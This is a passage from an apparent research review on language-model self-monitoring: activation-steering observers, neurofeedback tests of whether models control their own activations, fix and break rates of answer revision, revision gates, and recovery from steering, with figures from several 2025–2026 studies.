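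*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) calls such an estimate an observer, and tests observers in a case where the true value can be calculated. A hidden Markov model produces visible symbols from a hidden state that changes at random. For example, the state might be the weather and the symbols whether people carry umbrellas. The symbols don't reveal the state, but Bayes' rule gives its exact probability after each one. Erramilli trained a small transformer on symbols from two independent processes of this kind. The transformer predicted the symbols about as well as is mathematically possible, and a linear probe could read the probability for the first process from the transformer's activations almost perfectly.

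Erramilli then built ten observers with different kinds and amounts of error. One, for instance, used only the latest symbol. The transformer, the controller, the steering direction and the target stayed the same. The worse the observer, the further the loop ended up from its target, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Erramilli describes this as a sanity check, and any other result would have been strange in such a simple loop. More surprisingly, the probe sometimes worked slightly better than the exact probability, probably because the controller changes the transformer's own version of the probability, which the probe reads more directly.

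In a second test, Erramilli used an observer that mixed the first process with half as much of the second, and steered along a direction mixed in the same way. The squared error for the first process fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, not much worse than the 3.56 achieved with an exact observer. But the transformer's state for the second process, which the loop should have left alone, moved about twice as much as before (0.079 instead of 0.037). Since both the observer and the steering direction had changed, it is unclear which of them caused the extra movement. The result shows why steering studies also need to measure what the steering was not supposed to change, as Nguyen and colleagues did with MMLU.

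### Can a model be its own controller?

Researchers supplied the controller in each of these loops, but a self-monitoring system would have to adjust its own activations. Neuroscientists study a similar ability in people through neurofeedback. They record someone's brain activity, display it as a score, and ask the person to raise or lower the score using any mental strategy that works.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this method for models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They took sentences describing moral or immoral actions and recorded the activations that each one produced. They then chose a direction in the activations and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to where it fell along that direction. A prompt contained up to several hundred labelled sentences, all using the same direction, followed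 by one of three tasks:

- In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence.
- In the explicit control task, it had to write a new sentence whose activations would match a given label.
- In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied the sentence as well as the label, and the model had to shift its activations while processing words that it had not chosen.

The models succeeded to some extent at all three and improved with more examples. They did best when the direction came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. They did worse with directions that had no clear meaning, especially those along which the activations varied little. Control was much weaker when the researchers supplied the sentence. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control a small part of their internal activity.

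However, a simpler explanation for success on the reporting task is that the model works out from the examples that 1 means "moral" and labels new sentences by reading them. This requires no information about its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes two experiments that test this explanation. In the first, the researchers shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, which a model with access to them could in principle learn to report, but the direction no longer corresponded to any meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always guessing the more common label.

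In the second experiment, the researchers looked at the directions along which the activations vary most, which don't come from a moral label. They trained a simple classifier on only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer processes it, and it predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The same check explained the results of another task, in which models had to label how strongly they held a known fact against a contradictory claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B chose the right one of three labels 48% of the time for the known fact, while a classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names reached 57%.

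The shuffled-label test may be rather strict, because activations may hardly vary along a random direction, and Li and colleagues had found such directions harder to report. The input-only classifier doesn't have this problem. Neither experiment proves that the models lack access to their activations, but together they remove the reason to think that success at the reporting task requires such access.

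*Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the same explanation applies to control. A model that has understood the label can produce "moral" activations by writing a moral sentence. Supplying the sentence seems to prevent this, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* points out that the model may still prepare a moral sentence of its own, and traces of that preparation could appear in the activations while it processes the supplied words.

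### Hiding the target

*In-Context Neurofeedback*, from September 2026, therefore removes the labelled examples. The researchers told each model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score, without explaining how they calculated it. The score, from 0 to 100, came from a probe on the model's activations. Since the words never changed, a reader of the conversation could not tell what the score measured. After 50 rounds, the researchers compared conversations in which they had rewarded one side of the probe with those in which they had rewarded the other.

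They did this for four models, three kinds of content and five layers, and measured both the probe's output and how the model itself described the sentence, for instance as positive or negative. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 45 of the 120 comparisons. All the effects were small, below half a standard deviation for the probe's output, and inconsistent. Qwen3-8B produced 19 significant results out of 30, but the larger Qwen3-32B produced only 6.

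Forty-five significant results are far more than chance would produce, so the scores did affect the activations. But the models may not have been controlling them. More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment test, and a run of high scores might give a conversation a more positive tone, which a sentiment probe could detect. In many conversations, the probe's output also rose whichever side the researchers rewarded, and even when the scores were random.

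Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, dealt with these problems more directly. They used 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text, and asked models to raise the score in some conversations and lower it in others. They also ran conversations with random scores so that they could subtract any drift.

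In Baldelli and colleagues' first experiment, the models could write any sentences. Over 20 rounds, Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points in the requested direction, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the whole range for ordinary sentences. They then had one model write sentences that were scored on another model's activations. If Gemma were using privileged access to its own activations, it should have been better at moving its own score than an equally capable outsider. They found no such advantage for any of the five models. Gemma's success apparently came at least partly from learning which sentences worked. Qwen3.5-27B could learn this too, but two of the other models failed to move any model's score.

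In the second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues inserted a fixed sentence as the model's reply, so only the scores could make a difference. Seven of ten models showed no control over the score, and the other three showed very little. After 30 rounds, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it, at 1.8 points. The gap was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and only 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. Telling the two Qwen models how the score worked made no difference.

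Models seem to control their activations more easily when the target is named. Baldelli and colleagues cite a study by Kowalski and colleagues in which almost every model, when asked to think about a particular concept while copying an unrelated sentence, made that concept easier to detect in its activations. Those models only had to follow an instruction, whereas a model given a hidden score has to discover which internal change raises the score. The researchers still help considerably by measuring its activations and showing it the result after every attempt. A model correcting its own errors during ordinary use would have to make that measurement itself.

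## Having a language model check and revise its answer

Language models have little control over their own activations, but they can reread what they have written. The simplest way to have a model correct its errors is to show the model its answer, ask it to check, and take a second answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside help, such as a search result or a hint that the first answer was wrong. An answer counts as an error if it doesn't match an answer key, which the model never sees.

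### When revision raises accuracy

A second attempt can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers. The fix rate, $f$, is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate, $b$, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy after revision is

$$A' = A(1-b) + (1-A)f$$

which is higher than $A$ only if

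$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the more accurate a model already is, the higher its ratio of fix rate to break rate must be for revision to help, and that this threshold rises steeply. A model that is right 75% of the time has three right answers it could break for every wrong answer it could fix, so its fix rate must be more than three times its break rate. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times the break rate, which is impossible if the break rate is above 1/19, or about 5%, because the fix rate can't exceed 100%.

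Suppose revision always fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones.

| First accuracy | Gained from fixes | Lost to breaks | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 points | 2.5 points | 62.5% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 3.75 | 78.75% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4.5 | 88.5% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 4.75 | 91.75% |

Revising answers in the same way helps a model whose first answers are often wrong but harms one whose first answers are usually right. Two studies can therefore get different results on whether self-correction works just because one used harder questions.

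### From prompting to training

In 2023, several groups reported that models could improve their work just by criticising and rewriting it. The best-known method, Self-Refine, had a reported average improvement of 20%, as Oh notes in *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (2025). Jie Huang and colleagues soon found that models often did worse on reasoning problems after revising without outside feedback. In a result that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right at first and 183 after one round of revision. Only 9 answers were wrong at first, so revision corrected at most 9 and made between 8 and 17 correct answers wrong.

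Huang and colleagues also ran a version that used the answer key to select only the wrong answers for revision, so GPT-4 could not make a right answer wrong. It fixed four of the nine errors, which raised its score to 195. Some of the earlier successes had relied on this kind of help.

Ryo Kamoi and colleagues then reviewed the conflicting results. According to *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* in Communications of the ACM, they found that many papers reporting success had started with a poor prompt, which left easy improvements for the second attempt. Other papers had used tasks where wrong answers are easy to recognise. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is detecting errors. Another group found that models rate their own output too favourably, and that this bias grows with each round of revision.

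Researchers have since tried training models to correct themselves. SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind, uses two stages of reinforcement learning, with rewards that encourage effective corrections. But correcting itself more often does not necessarily make a model more accurate. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compares several methods on mathematics and finds that some whose models correct themselves often have lower final accuracy than its own method, which produces fewer corrections. It suggests that those models had learned to make corrections whether or not they were needed.

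### Fix and break rates in recent models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with publicly available weights on up to three benchmarks: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

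*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable commercial models, including versions of Claude and Gemini. The tests were SAT logic puzzles, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula is true; BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The paper reports fixes and breaks as shares of all questions, and the table shows these converted to fix and break rates.

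| Model and task | First accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Fix ÷ break | Ratio needed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | −0.3 |
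| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | no breaks | 3.1 | +18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12.4% | 77.3% | 0.16 | 0.12 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH (multiple choice) | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 7.2 | 5.3 | +1.1 |

The two Llama models fixed wrong answers at the same rate, but the smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points while the larger one lost 1.1, because the smaller one had so few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku was a more extreme case on Humanity's Last Exam. It abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers and still gained 2.5 points, though the gain was not statistically significant. It started at 11%, and even a nearly random second guess can raise a score that low.

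Revision worked best on SAT problems, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. On these problems, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average across the five models that Stav and colleagues tested, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Across the BBEH sub-tasks, gains also tended to be larger where two other language models judged the answers easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). This agrees with Kamoi and colleagues' point about detection. However, the models revised their SAT answers directly but wrote a critique first on BBEH, so the procedure could explain part of the difference in results.

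Several of Zhang's results should be read with caution. Llama-3.1-8B's first score of 17.4% on GSM8K is far below what the model can do, since Oh got 68% from it on a sample of the same problems using Self-Refine. Probably either Zhang's first prompt left the model little room to work out the answer, or the scoring missed correct answers in an unexpected format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns about this scoring problem in small and medium-sized models, because a second attempt that only fixes the format can look like a corrected mistake.

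An unchanged score can also be misleading. OLMo-3-7B got 533 GSM8K problems right both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 432 cases, that was because Zhang's procedure kept the first answer by default. Zhang could check the individual records for only two of the 82 combinations, and the other counts come from saved summaries.

How often models fix or break their answers also depends on the prompt. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers on BoolQ. Accuracy fell on average under all five, and least under the neutral one. When the instruction encouraged switching more strongly, the models broke more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Extra material in the prompt can also make revisions worse. Reitich had a model revise 357 computer programs that already passed their tests. The model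 broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when the prompt included material written by another model.

A model that is told its answer is wrong may still not find the right one. In an experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers told five models whether each of their answers was correct. This raised accuracy by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o) compared with ordinary self-reflection. The questions had four options, so a model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would fix about a third of its errors.

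Stronger models may have more trouble correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. It suggests that a strong model has already avoided the easy mistakes, so the ones left are hard to fix. If this holds generally, better models fix a smaller share of their errors and also need a higher ratio of fix rate to break rate for revision to help. Gemini 3 Pro still gained slightly on BBEH because it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one.

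### Where Gemma's gain came from

Kumaran and colleagues found that revision raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on 7,227 trivia questions from 75.5% to 79.2%. At that starting accuracy, revision helps only if the share of wrong answers the model corrects is more than 3.1 times the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. Gemma easily exceeded that ratio.

Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, counting both those it had rejected and those it had endorsed. Between 29% and 34% of the new answers were right, so it fixed roughly 250 to 290. The net gain of 3.7 points is about 267 answers, so Gemma could have changed only a few right answers to wrong ones.

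A second estimate comes from the significance test that Kumaran and colleagues report. McNemar's test compares the number of fixes, $F$, with the number of breaks, $B$:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(F-B)^2}{F+B}$$

The reported value of 202.3, with $F-B = 267$, gives about 352 changes in correctness, about 310 of them fixes and 43 breaks. The number of fixes is slightly higher than in the first estimate, partly because of rounding. On these figures, Gemma fixed about 18% of its wrong answers and broke less than 1% of its right ones, so the first rate was more than 20 times the second.

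Gemma missed most of its errors, which limited how much it gained from revising its answers. It confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones (69% by the counts used here). If it had rejected all 1,764 wrong answers and fixed a third of them, its accuracy would have risen by about 8 points. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the errors it missed may be harder to fix than the ones it caught.

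A model that detects more of its errors does not necessarily fix more of them. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. Qwen rejected about half of its wrong answers, compared with 31% for Gemma. But when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was correct only 27% of the time. That works out to fixing about 14% of its wrong answers, somewhat less than Gemma.

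Kumaran and colleagues argue that the improvement can't come from lucky sampling on the second attempt, since the models always wrote the most probable token. But the first prompt forbade reasoning or explanation, while the second only asked what the model believed the correct answer was. The second answers were usually longer and often included reasoning, so some of the gain could come from the freedom to reason, even if Gemma hadn't detected a mistake. To test this, the researchers could have asked the question again, still allowing reasoning, but without showing the first answer.

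The longer answers were also harder to score. Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge both attempts, and it agreed with simple text matching on 93% of the first answers but only 84% of the second. A long answer that mentions several candidates may be more likely to be accepted, which would inflate the gain.

### What the signal after the answer predicts

The probe described earlier, at the line break after Gemma's answer, predicted the Y or N even better over all questions than over the wrong answers alone. Its AUROC over all questions was 0.986, compared with 0.800 for stated confidence and 0.908 for the best combination of outward signals. Its score also had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma preferred one letter over the other.

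Kumaran and colleagues then asked whether the same activations show which errors Gemma can fix. They looked only at the 856 wrong answers it had changed, because an unchanged wrong answer stays wrong. Outward signals did about as well as chance (0.5). Stated confidence scored 0.524 and the best combination of signals scored 0.475, while the activation probe scored 0.614.

That is a weak signal. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was right. If Kumaran and colleagues measured this on the same 856 answers, the activations improve the prediction very little over the text alone.

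The results were stronger for Qwen, where the probe scored 0.679 and outward signals scored 0.575. They were also stronger on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There, Gemma's probe reached 0.862 while outward signals stayed at chance. However, MNLI has only three labels, so a model that rejects one has only two left. A probe trained on trivia also did little better than chance at predicting successful revisions on MNLI, and one trained on MNLI did no better than chance on trivia, so the probes don't seem to detect a general signal that an error is fixable.

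The probe may be detecting questions whose answers Gemma partly knows. To control for this, Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 fresh answers to each question and used the share that were right as a measure of knowledge. Adding the probe still improved predictions of whether the second answer was right, from 0.915 to 0.934. But scores that high suggest that the analysis included all the questions, most of which Gemma answered correctly and did not change. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about the 856 cases where the prediction is difficult.

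The patching experiments test whether the signal influences the verdict. After the researchers scrambled an answer's tokens, restoring the line break's activations brought back most of Gemma's ability to judge the answer. Restoring activations worked best at layer 15 for the last token of the answer, layer 30 for the line break and layer 35 for the last token of the instruction. Kumaran and colleagues infer from this order that the evaluation begins at the answer, takes shape at the line break and then passes to the point where Gemma writes its verdict.

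Wiping out the line break alone did not reduce sensitivity. At layer 27, however, wiping out the last token of the answer reduced sensitivity from 1.20 to 0.82, and wiping out both tokens reduced it to 0.31. The line break therefore contributes to sensitivity when the copy of the signal in the last answer token is missing.

These experiments measured only the Y or N. The researchers did not alter the signal and then let Gemma revise its answer, so the causal evidence covers detecting errors but not correcting them. They suggest using the signal to decide which answers a model should revise, but did not test this.

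### Revising only some answers

A gate is a rule that decides which answers a model should revise. Suppose it sends a share $p$ of the wrong answers and a share $q$ of the right answers for revision. *The Calibration Floor* gives the resulting change in accuracy, which in the notation used here is

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,p f - A\,q b$$

where $f$ and $b$ are now the fix and break rates among the answers sent. The gate has to send wrong answers more often than right ones to be better than random selection. A random gate has $p = q$, so on average it gets the same share of the gain or loss from revising everything. For example, if revising everything loses 8 points, a random gate that revises half of the answers loses about 4.

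Gemma's own verdicts could be used to choose which answers it revises. Gemma rejected 31% of its wrong answers but only 2% of its right ones, and rejected answers made up about 9% of the total. Revising only those would have kept around 180 fixes and at most 43 breaks, raising accuracy by 1.9 to 2.5 points, compared with 3.7 points from revising everything. This would avoid most of the second attempts, but accuracy would be lower than with revising everything, because Gemma broke so few right answers that there was little damage to prevent.

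Zhang trained gates on information available after the first answer, such as confidence and formatting, and compared them with always revising and never revising.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Llama's accuracy was 26 points higher with the gate than with no revision, but all except 0.6 of those points came from revision itself. Qwen2.5-7B is the best case for monitoring. Revising every answer lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points, so a random gate would also have lowered it, but the trained gate raised it by 5.2 points. With Qwen3-Coder, the gate prevented a gain of nearly 28 points.

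Zhang also used a selector to choose among the three policies for each model and benchmark. In 10 of the 82 combinations, its choice did worse than never revising. Zhang treats all the gate results as exploratory, because the surviving records don't show whether every gate was tested on questions that weren't used to train it. This uncertainty matters most for Qwen2.5-7B, which benefited most from the gate.

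A loop with several rounds also needs a rule for when to stop. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) proposes stopping when another round is not expected to help. The rule uses separate estimates of how often the checker is wrong and how often revision fixes a wrong answer or breaks a right one. Rounds after the first may not be worth running. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tried up to five rounds and found almost no improvement after the first.

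### Controllers that decide when to check

A controller can also intervene before a model has finished its answer. In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) added one to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They based it on Nelson and Narens' two levels, with the reasoning model doing the task and a separate, much smaller language model monitoring it.

The small model first summarises the problem, rates its difficulty and chooses a reasoning strategy. As the reasoning model works, a program counts certain words in each chunk of text. Words such as "let" and "assume" prompt a check for factual errors, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" prompt a check for poor strategy. The small model runs the check when the count passes a threshold, or when too many chunks pass without a check. If the check finds a fault, the controller inserts advice into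 the reasoning. The controller ends the reasoning if it exceeds a limit based on the problem's difficulty.

The abstract of the Meta-R1 paper reports an improvement of up to 27.3%. This matches a comparison on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, where one version of Meta-R1 scored 70% and the weakest rival scored 55%. The unmodified model scored 64.4%. A more useful test, on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, removed only the checking stage.

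| Version | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 94.2% | 2,129 | 93.5% | 3,844 |
| Meta-R1 without checking | 94.5% | 650 | 93.8% | 2,770 |
| Full Meta-R1 | 95.9% | 691 | 94.5% | 2,903 |

Checking added 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.7 points on MATH500, though the second gain is only three or four problems out of 500. It used about 5% more tokens, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the gains. But the advice came from a separate small model, so this is not strictly self-correction. Dong and colleagues also don't compare using word counts to time the checks with checking at random times. The advice might help just as much at arbitrary moments, and some checks already ran on a schedule.

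*Active Inference Control* describes a controller that uses a small classifier to read the model's internal embeddings at each step and choose whether to let it continue, accept its answer or intervene to correct the reasoning. The model is s1, which researchers had improved by giving it a larger, fixed token budget. The abstract reports higher accuracy than s1 on three benchmarks but gives no figures. A fair test would compare the controller with a version that can stop the reasoning but not intervene, because stopping at a good moment can raise accuracy without correcting anything.

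*Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) uses only a prompt, which tells the model to plan, monitor its work and evaluate the result. It reports "a threefold increase in successful self-correction", based on the judgments of volunteers who read answers by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, and decided whether it had recovered from its errors.

| Prompt | Errors | Successfully improved |
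|---|---|---|
| Plan, monitor and evaluate | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| Standard | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Chain of thought (reason step by step) | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| Zero-shot | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Three comparison prompts combined | 43 | 7 (16%) |

The threefold increase is therefore a rise from 7 of 43 errors to 12 of 24. Nearly half of the errors in the comparison group came from the standard prompt, which asked for an answer without intermediate steps and so gave the model little chance to show a correction. Excluding that prompt, the comparison is 6 of 23 against 12 of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table also doesn't show how often each prompt led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

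The accuracy results were less favourable. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 91.7% with both the standard prompt and the new one. The new prompt lowered the score of Llama-3-8B, which has no special training for reasoning, from 80.7% to 69.6%. On CorrectBench, which Elenjical and colleagues included to test error diagnosis, the new prompt raised Llama's score from 52.9% to 68.1%, but chain of thought raised it to 75.0%. Most of the benefit on CorrectBench seems to come from writing out the reasoning.

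Elenjical and colleagues also built a controller that chooses either the standard prompt or the longer one for each question. It chooses before the model has written anything, using only the question, so it predicts difficulty and can't detect errors. On CorrectBench it lowered Llama's score from 68.1% to 57.3%, apparently because it misclassified short but difficult questions as easy.

### Separating monitoring from extra computation

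Checking an answer takes time that the model could instead spend reasoning for longer, or answering several times and taking a majority vote. So a higher score after revision doesn't show that the check caused the improvement. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, random retries produced more than half the gain that confidence-based retries did. Stav and colleagues compare two or three calls to the model with one, so their results can't rule out a similar effect. They leave comparisons with repeated sampling to future work.

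Oh's system shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of monitoring. It prompts Llama-3.1-8B to rate a problem's difficulty, choose one of 20 strategies, solve the problem and score its own solution. If the average score is below 0.85, the system tries again, with up to three attempts in total. It solved 75.4% of 659 GSM8K problems, compared with 68.4% for Self-Refine. But it also took 38% longer per problem, and the difficulty rating controlled how many tokens the model could use.

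Oh's system also had outside help, because GPT-4 had produced the list of strategies. About 70% of the problems needed only one cycle, so much of the advantage probably came from better first attempts. Oh does not report how the model does with a single ordinary attempt, but in Elenjical and colleagues' tests the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 80.7% on GSM8K that way. A simple prompt may therefore do as well as the whole loop, although the two studies used different prompts and samples of problems.

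*CyberCorrect* (2026) reports a gain from a more elaborate loop inspired by control theory. Its detector combines the model's stated confidence, a check of the reasoning and the agreement between several answers to the same question. A controller then writes repair instructions for the type of error found. The system scored 79.8% on 440 reasoning tasks, 6.2 points above the best earlier self-correction method, and reduced harmful over-correction by 41%. But the detector's extra answers could also have gone into a majority vote, so the natural comparison is a vote that uses the same total number of tokens.

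## Corrections in the middle of an answer

In the experiments on revision, a researcher or a program decided when the model should check its work. A model may also interrupt itself partway through an answer, writing "wait, that's not right" and starting again as if it had noticed a mistake.

A phrase that announces a correction is weak evidence of self-monitoring, because it could have at least three causes. The model could be imitating the many people who correct themselves in its training data, which it can do whether or not anything is wrong. It could be responding to the visible text, because it processes its own earlier sentences much as it would process anyone's. Or it could be responding to an internal signal that carries information the text doesn't.

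The last two are hard to separate in ordinary use. A transformer computes its activations from the tokens so far, so copying the text into the same model reproduces the activations. Steering changes the activations directly, so the text alone no longer determines them.

### Recovery from steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. An error in this study is therefore a failure to stay on topic rather than a false statement. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. A second language model split each response into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and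 scored how well each attempt answered the question. The researchers set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100.

In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation with a stray reference to a law of optics. The answer's score rose from 0 to 75.

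Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. The last attempt scored higher than the first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all responses. Four smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses, so these models don't habitually restart on such questions. Steering with vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of the autoencoder gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the result doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

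Size may not explain the gap between models. Llama-3.3-70B also differs from the others in its training, and McKenzie and colleagues steered it at a layer they chose partly because it gave clearer recoveries. They counted only announced restarts. When they tried to score silent recoveries too, their automatic judge gave high marks to responses that had never gone off topic.

### Is the visible text enough?

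To test whether the model has to detect the steering itself, the researchers copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses into a fresh run without steering. The model continued as if it had written them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the copied text, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model restarted on the same questions only 2–3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

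Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. The difference in restart rates is probably exaggerated, because the test required long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the steered model had restarted early. But the success rates suggest that steering mainly makes it harder for the model to produce a good second attempt.

The steering continues after the model restarts its answer, yet the new attempt often stays on topic. Recent on-topic sentences might be enough to keep the next ones on topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text for each of 447 recoveries.

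| Text that the judge scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steered response with nothing supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The supplied passage was as long as the model's own corrected text and produced about 22 of the 46 points of improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of a restart may help more than ordinary on-topic text, or that restarting may activate other internal features.

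Selection could also explain part of the difference. A restart counts as a recovery only if it raised the score. If all 447 cases met that definition, the 54.5 comes only from successful attempts, while the continuations of supplied passages include failures. Generating several new continuations from each restart phrase, and counting the failures, would remove this bias.

### Removing features linked to restarts

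McKenzie and colleagues next looked for features involved in restarting. They paired answers with the wrong questions, compared the activations with those for correctly paired answers, and found 26 features that differed. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce restarts (7.9%).

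These features therefore help to cause restarts, though three quarters of the restarts happened without them. This fits with the copied-text result. The researchers picked features that respond to whether an answer matches its question, which is a property of the text, so the features could be part of how off-topic text leads to a restart. Not all 26 are simple detectors of off-topic text, since about half were at least as active when the answer matched.

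A repeat on 20 new questions is less conclusive than the 30–45% reductions reported by McKenzie and colleagues suggest. Removing all 26 features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a reduction of only 24%. Removing only the features that were more active off topic lowered it to 3.3%, and removing only the others lowered it to 2.9%. Each condition had about 240 responses, so these rates amount to 12, 9, 8 and 7 recoveries.

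### More restarts, but not better ones

Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that helped barely changed, from 51% to 47%, so the instruction made the model restart more readily without making each restart more effective. Testing the same instruction without steering would show how many needless restarts it causes.

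McKenzie and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples in which a model goes off topic, admits it and starts its answer again. They trained Llama only on the text from the admission onwards, so that it would not learn to go off topic. Llama restarted more often under steering as the number of these examples in the training data increased. The share of restarts that helped remained about the same, even though the examples included good answers to the same 38 questions.

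The model had learned to restart more often but not to correct itself better. However, continued steering may have limited the quality of second attempts, and the researchers tried only one training recipe, with no steering during training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that training on artificial reasoning errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when the artificial errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

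### Inserting doubt after a reasoning step

A few words of text can also trigger a correction when the error is mathematical. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters state their confidence after every step of a solution. A stronger model then located the first wrong step in each of 2,017 flawed solutions. Average stated confidence at that step was between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position, stated confidence distinguished wrong steps from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

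Theron then replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue, after both wrong and sound steps. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | After a wrong step: 95% → 10% | After a sound step: 95% → 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
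| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

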